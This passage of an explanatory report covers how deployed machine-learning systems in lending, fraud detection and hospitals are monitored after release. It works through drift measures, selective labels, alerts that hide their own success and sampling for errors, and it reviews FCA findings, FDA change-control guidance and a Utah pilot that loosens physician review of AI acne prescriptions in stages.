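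(0.4 − 0.5) × ln(0.4/0.5) + 0 + (0.3 − 0.2) × ln(0.3/0.2) = 0.022 + 0.041 = 0.063.

By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 counts as stable, so the lender would do nothing even though the share of high-risk applicants has risen by half.

Statistical tests have the opposite fault when there is a lot of data. If the share of payments made by phone rises from 50.0% to 50.3% between two days with a million payments each, the change is highly significant on a standard test, but it probably makes no difference to the fraud model.

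Neither method can detect concept drift, a change in how inputs relate to outcomes. If fraudsters learn to copy a cardholder's usual purchases, the inputs and scores will look normal while the model misses more frauds. The monitoring review found that shifts in inputs and scores were among the things firms monitor most often, but only two of its 94 sources covered concept drift. That is understandable, since firms need real outcomes to detect it.

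### The applicants a lender refuses

A lender learns whether someone repays only if it lends them the money, a problem statisticians call selective labels. Suppose 10,000 people apply for a loan and the model refuses 4,000. Of the 6,000 who get loans, 240 default, or 4%. The lender doesn't know how many of the refused applicants would have defaulted, and the rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 25%.

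| | If 5% of the refused would have defaulted | If 25% would have |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good customers turned away | 3,800 | 3,000 |
| Would-be defaulters turned away | 200 | 1,000 |
| Share of all would-be defaulters that the model stopped | 45% | 81% |

The lender's records are identical in both cases. But refusing 4,000 people at random would stop about 40% of the would-be defaulters, so the model is hardly worth having in the first case and very good in the second. Retraining won't help either, because if the model wrongly marks down self-employed people, the lender makes few loans to them and collects little evidence of the error.

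The most reliable remedy is to approve a few of the refused applicants at random. Suppose the lender approves 200 of the 4,000 and 30 of them default. Their default rate is 15%, with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, so the lender can estimate that it turned away between 3,200 and 3,600 applicants who would have repaid. If it loses €5,000 on each default and earns €400 on each repaid loan, the experiment costs about €82,000. Halving the margin of error would take four times as many loans and cost about €330,000. The lender also has to wait a year for the results, and a default can hurt the borrower as well as the lender.

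A lender could reduce the cost by choosing only applicants who narrowly failed, but it would learn nothing about the rest. It could also ask a credit bureau whether the applicants it refused repaid loans from other lenders. This is cheaper, but those accepted by another lender are probably better risks than the average refused applicant.

Random approvals suit card fraud better, because each payment is small and there are many of them. At a million remote payments a day, the hypothetical model flags about 10,600, of which about 612 are frauds. If the bank normally refuses flagged payments, it could approve a random 1% of them. In a month that would release about 3,200 payments, including some 180 frauds, and let the bank estimate the model's precision to within about a percentage point. If the average fraud is €100, these frauds would cost about €18,000 a month. The method isn't an option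 for aircraft collision warnings, because ignoring even a small random sample could cause a crash.

### Alerts that prevent what they predict

Suppose a hospital's sepsis model flags 100 of 1,000 patients, and 60 of those 100 would develop sepsis without early treatment. Doctors treat the flagged patients early and prevent 30 of those 60 cases. Another 20 patients, whom the model did not flag, also develop sepsis.

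| | Without treatment | In the hospital's records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sepsis among the 100 flagged patients | 60 | 30 |
| Sepsis among the other 900 | 20 | 20 |
| Precision | 60% | 30% |
| Sensitivity | 75% | 60% |

The more often doctors prevent the harm a model predicts, the less accurate the model looks, because each prevented case looks like a false alarm in the hospital's records. If the hospital retrains the model on these records, the next version will underestimate the danger to patients with the same warning signs and may stop flagging some of them.

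Records can also make a model look better than it is. Doctors may order more blood tests for flagged patients and so find mild sepsis that they would have missed in other patients. Both effects can happen on the same ward, and the hospital can't separate them by looking at the totals.

Hiding a random tenth of the alerts would give an unbiased measure of the model. In this example the hospital would hide ten alerts and allow about three cases of sepsis that it could have prevented, which few ethics committees would accept. A more acceptable design is to introduce the model one ward at a time and compare sepsis rates in wards with and without it. This measures whether patients do better, which is what the hospital wants to know, but it takes a lot of patients. If the alerts cut sepsis from 80 to 50 cases per 1,000 patients, the hospital needs about 1,050 patients in each group for an 80% chance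 of detecting the difference. If the alerts cut sepsis only to 70, the hospital needs about 11,000 in each group. Patients on the same ward tend to resemble each other, which raises both numbers.

A hospital can also have doctors read a sample of flagged patients' records up to the moment of the alert, without seeing what happened next, and judge whether each patient needed treatment. Doctors will disagree about some cases, so each record needs at least two readers.

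### Errors that nobody reports

Software that misses a fracture doesn't produce an error message. The patient may come back a month later in pain, and the doctor who then finds the fracture may not know that software read the first scan. US device makers have to report adverse events, but those reports depend on somebody connecting the harm to the device.

The usual remedy is to have experts check a random sample of cases, including ones the model cleared. When errors are rare, experts must check many cases to find any. If the model is wrong in 0.5% of the cases it clears and the hospital checks 200 of them, there is a 37% chance that the sample contains no errors. Checking 200 cases at the Boston reviewers' pace would take about 24 hours.

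A hospital can find more errors in the same time by checking more of the cases near the model's threshold, but to estimate the overall error rate it must then weight each group's rate by the group's size. Suppose there are 1,000 cases near the threshold and 9,000 well below it, and staff check 100 of each. They find 10 errors in the first group and one in the second. Pooling the samples gives 11 errors in 200, or 5.5%. The correct estimate is 10% of 1,000 plus 1% of 9,000, which is 190 errors in 10,000 cases, or 1.9%. Almost half of that estimate comes from the one error found in the second group, so the exact figure is unreliable.

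Companies increasingly use a second language model to grade the first one's answers. This is cheap enough to do for every case, but both models may miss the same errors, so someone still has to check a sample of the grades. The early recalls that Lee and colleagues found are a good reason to do most of the sampling in the first months.

### How well monitoring works

There is little evidence that monitoring catches errors. The monitoring review, published in November 2026, covers 37 academic papers and 57 other sources, mostly the websites of companies that sell monitoring tools. Of these 94 sources, 78 present a method or tool.

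| Evidence that the method or tool works | Sources |
| --- | --- |
| No formal evaluation | 45 |
| Test on stored data or in a controlled study | 24 |
| Test in live production | 9 |

Of the 45 sources without an evaluation, 42 are outside the academic literature. Companies' websites rarely describe experiments, so the count doesn't show that their tools fail. The websites instead advertise how widely the tools are used. One company says that more than 4,000 teams use its product, and another says that it has monitored 10 billion predictions. Neither figure shows how many errors the tools found or missed.

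The review divides a system into five layers: preparing the data, running the model, coordinating agents, the servers, and the business process that uses the output. No source covered all five, and only eight covered four. Monitoring only the model would not detect payments that never reach it, as at Metro Bank.

Detection and alerting are now mostly automatic, but people still have to set the thresholds and find out what went wrong. Sources most often mentioned difficulty tracing a fault to its cause (31 sources) and unclear responsibilities or missing skills (30). Fifteen mentioned missing or late outcomes, and only eight of the 94 offered a way to handle this, mainly by using proxies. The review also lists as unsolved how to monitor a system whose own interventions change the data, as in the sepsis example.

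Health care seems to have made no more progress. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) examined 25 earlier reviews of clinical AI. The reviews consistently recommended monitoring after release, but they agreed little on how to do it, how bad the results should get before a hospital acts, or what the hospital should then do. Several of the reviews probably draw on the same studies, so their agreement on monitoring is weaker support for it than it looks.

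### The Financial Conduct Authority's findings

Britain's FCA published *AI in financial services* on October 19, 2026, with examples of good practice and areas for improvement drawn from its supervision, talks with firms and its own testing schemes. According to an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, reproduced in LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), the FCA publication concentrates on the treatment of customers, especially vulnerable ones; governance and accountability; and whether services keep running when something fails.

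Most of the commentary has been about what firms do badly. A media alert in *Data Quality for AI Governance* (Wraight, 2026) lists weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring. *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (O'Hanlon, 2026) points to firms' dependence on the companies that supply their AI. Lawyers expect the FCA to crack down on failings it found at more than 200 firms, according to Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*.

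These complaints fit the monitoring review, in which unclear responsibility was one of the two most common difficulties. In the invented bank, the fraud team might assume that the supplier is watching for drift, while the supplier assumes that the bank will call if anything looks wrong. The supplier can see that scores are rising, but only the bank knows which payments its customers later disputed, so it can't delegate all the checking, even to an honest and competent supplier.

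Six months before the FCA paper, the law firm WilmerHale concluded in *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026) that the regulator expects firms to understand where their training data came from, watch for drift and monitor continuously. It also thought that senior managers remain responsible for systems their firm has outsourced. British rules make named executives answerable for parts of a firm's business, so a bank should be able to name the person who would have to act if the fraud model's flags doubled overnight.

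The FCA doesn't plan special rules for AI, and firms have struggled to work out how the existing ones apply. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, thinks the paper does little to clarify what the regulator expects, according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026). His concern is fair if a bank wants to know how large a sample to check or how much drift is too much.

Firms can get more specific help by testing a system together with the regulator. The FCA's AI Live Testing scheme began working with its first firms in October 2025. The FCA planned two groups of roughly five to ten firms each and promised an evaluation report after about 12 months (FCA, 2025). Firms that volunteer are probably better run than average, so their results will be better evidence of what is possible than of what is normal.

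### Updating a medical device after approval

Every remedy described so far depends on the model staying the same long enough to be measured. The FDA also assumed a stable product when it wrote its rules for medical devices. It judges a device at one point in time, and the manufacturer generally needs a new submission for a significant change.

Since 2022, US law has allowed a manufacturer to get some changes approved in advance with a predetermined change control plan. The idea goes back to an FDA proposal of 2019, according to Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). The final guidance for AI devices is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), published in August 2025. It recommends that a plan contain:

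- a description of the planned changes
- the methods the manufacturer will use to develop, test and release them
- an assessment of how the changes could affect the device's benefits and risks

The FDA reviews the plan when it reviews the device, and the manufacturer can then make any change the plan covers without a new submission, as long as the device remains safe and effective. The guidance covers all three main routes to the US market, including 510(k) clearance. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance also explains what the labeling must include and which changes still need a new submission.

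Suppose a company sells software that looks for eye disease in photographs from one make of camera. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software for a second make and release the new version if that version detects at least 87% of cases and correctly clears at least 89% of healthy patients in a new test of a fixed size. Extending the software to another disease would presumably need a new submission, because that would change what the device is for.

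A plan like this sets an acceptance criterion that the regulator has seen before the test. But if the plan only required each version to be within one percentage point of the last, four updates could take sensitivity from 87% to 83% without any of them failing the test. Comparing every version with the one the FDA authorized would prevent that. The company should also use new test cases for each update.

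Faster updates also leave less time to measure each version. A company that releases one every quarter gets three months of live results for each, and a missed eye disease may take much longer to be discovered. Hospitals would also have to record which version analyzed each photograph. Even a new serving engine can change the result in borderline cases, so the record should cover the software around the model too.

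### What the FDA asked and what came of it

In September 2025 the FDA asked for comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. Its questions, listed in Yoo and Bailey's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, covered which metrics to use, where to find data on patients' outcomes, what should trigger a closer look, and how doctors' use of a device changes over time. In an earlier draft guidance, the agency had recommended that manufacturers plan how to detect and respond to a drop in performance. Yoo and Bailey thought the FDA might eventually require such plans as a condition of authorization.

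Comments closed on December 1, 2025. When the Congressional Research Service summarized the regulation of AI devices in June 2026, it mentioned no resulting guidance or rule. Congress had meanwhile ordered the FDA to report on whether it needs new legal powers to oversee the performance of these devices after release. Some people think it does, while others argue that existing law is flexible enough.

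Part of the difficulty is that no one has all the information. The manufacturer knows which version produced a result but seldom learns what happened to the patient, while the hospital may learn what happened but often doesn't know the version. A rule that required only the manufacturer to monitor would mostly produce reports on drift in scans and scores, unless hospitals also had to send back diagnoses, which would raise privacy law issues and take staff time.

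The FDA's February 2026 guidance on software assurance covers a different kind of software, the programs a device maker uses to run its factory and quality system. Under the guidance, a maker should first consider what would happen if the program failed. If a failure could foreseeably endanger patients, the maker should test thoroughly, with written test scripts and expected results. Otherwise, lighter, less formal testing is enough. Makers may use the software's logs as evidence instead of screenshots.

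This approach suits machine learning in some ways, because it focuses effort where an error would do harm and accepts data gathered during use. But a log shows only that the software ran and what it produced, not whether the output was correct. Suppose a manufacturer uses a model to sort customers' complaints and send the dangerous ones to its safety team. The log will show that the model sorted 5,000 complaints and rejected none, but someone still has to read a sample of those marked harmless to find out whether any describe an injured patient.

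### Loosening supervision in steps

A state-approved pilot that began in Utah on October 5, 2026 shows how a regulator can release a system gradually while collecting evidence. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes an AI from Nolla Health that can write new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a sample each week.

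The short list may protect patients more than the reviews do, because it limits how much harm a wrong choice can cause. It also makes the reviews easier, since a physician can quickly judge a choice between a few creams.

The reviews can rule out a high error rate, but not a low one. If the AI makes a serious mistake in 3% of cases, there is about a 5% chance that 100 prescriptions would contain none. At a 1% error rate, the chance is 37%. A clean record over 500 patients would rule out error rates above about 0.6%. These figures hold only if the physicians notice every mistake, which is less likely in the first stage because they see the AI's choice before they approve it. A few of them could choose a treatment before seeing the AI's.

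Weekly samples are mainly useful for catching sudden changes. If a faulty update raises the error rate to 5% and a physician checks 20 prescriptions a week, the physician has a 64% chance of finding a mistake in the first week and a 95% chance within three weeks, during which the AI continues to treat patients.

A physician's approval also doesn't show that the treatment worked. Acne creams often take two or three months to reach their full effect. If the service took on 50 patients a week, it would reach its 500th in ten weeks, before many of the first patients could tell whether their skin had improved. Some of those whose skin got worse will stop using the cream and never report it. The company could ask every patient for a photograph after 12 weeks and have a physician compare it with the original. It should also follow up with anyone the AI declined to treat.
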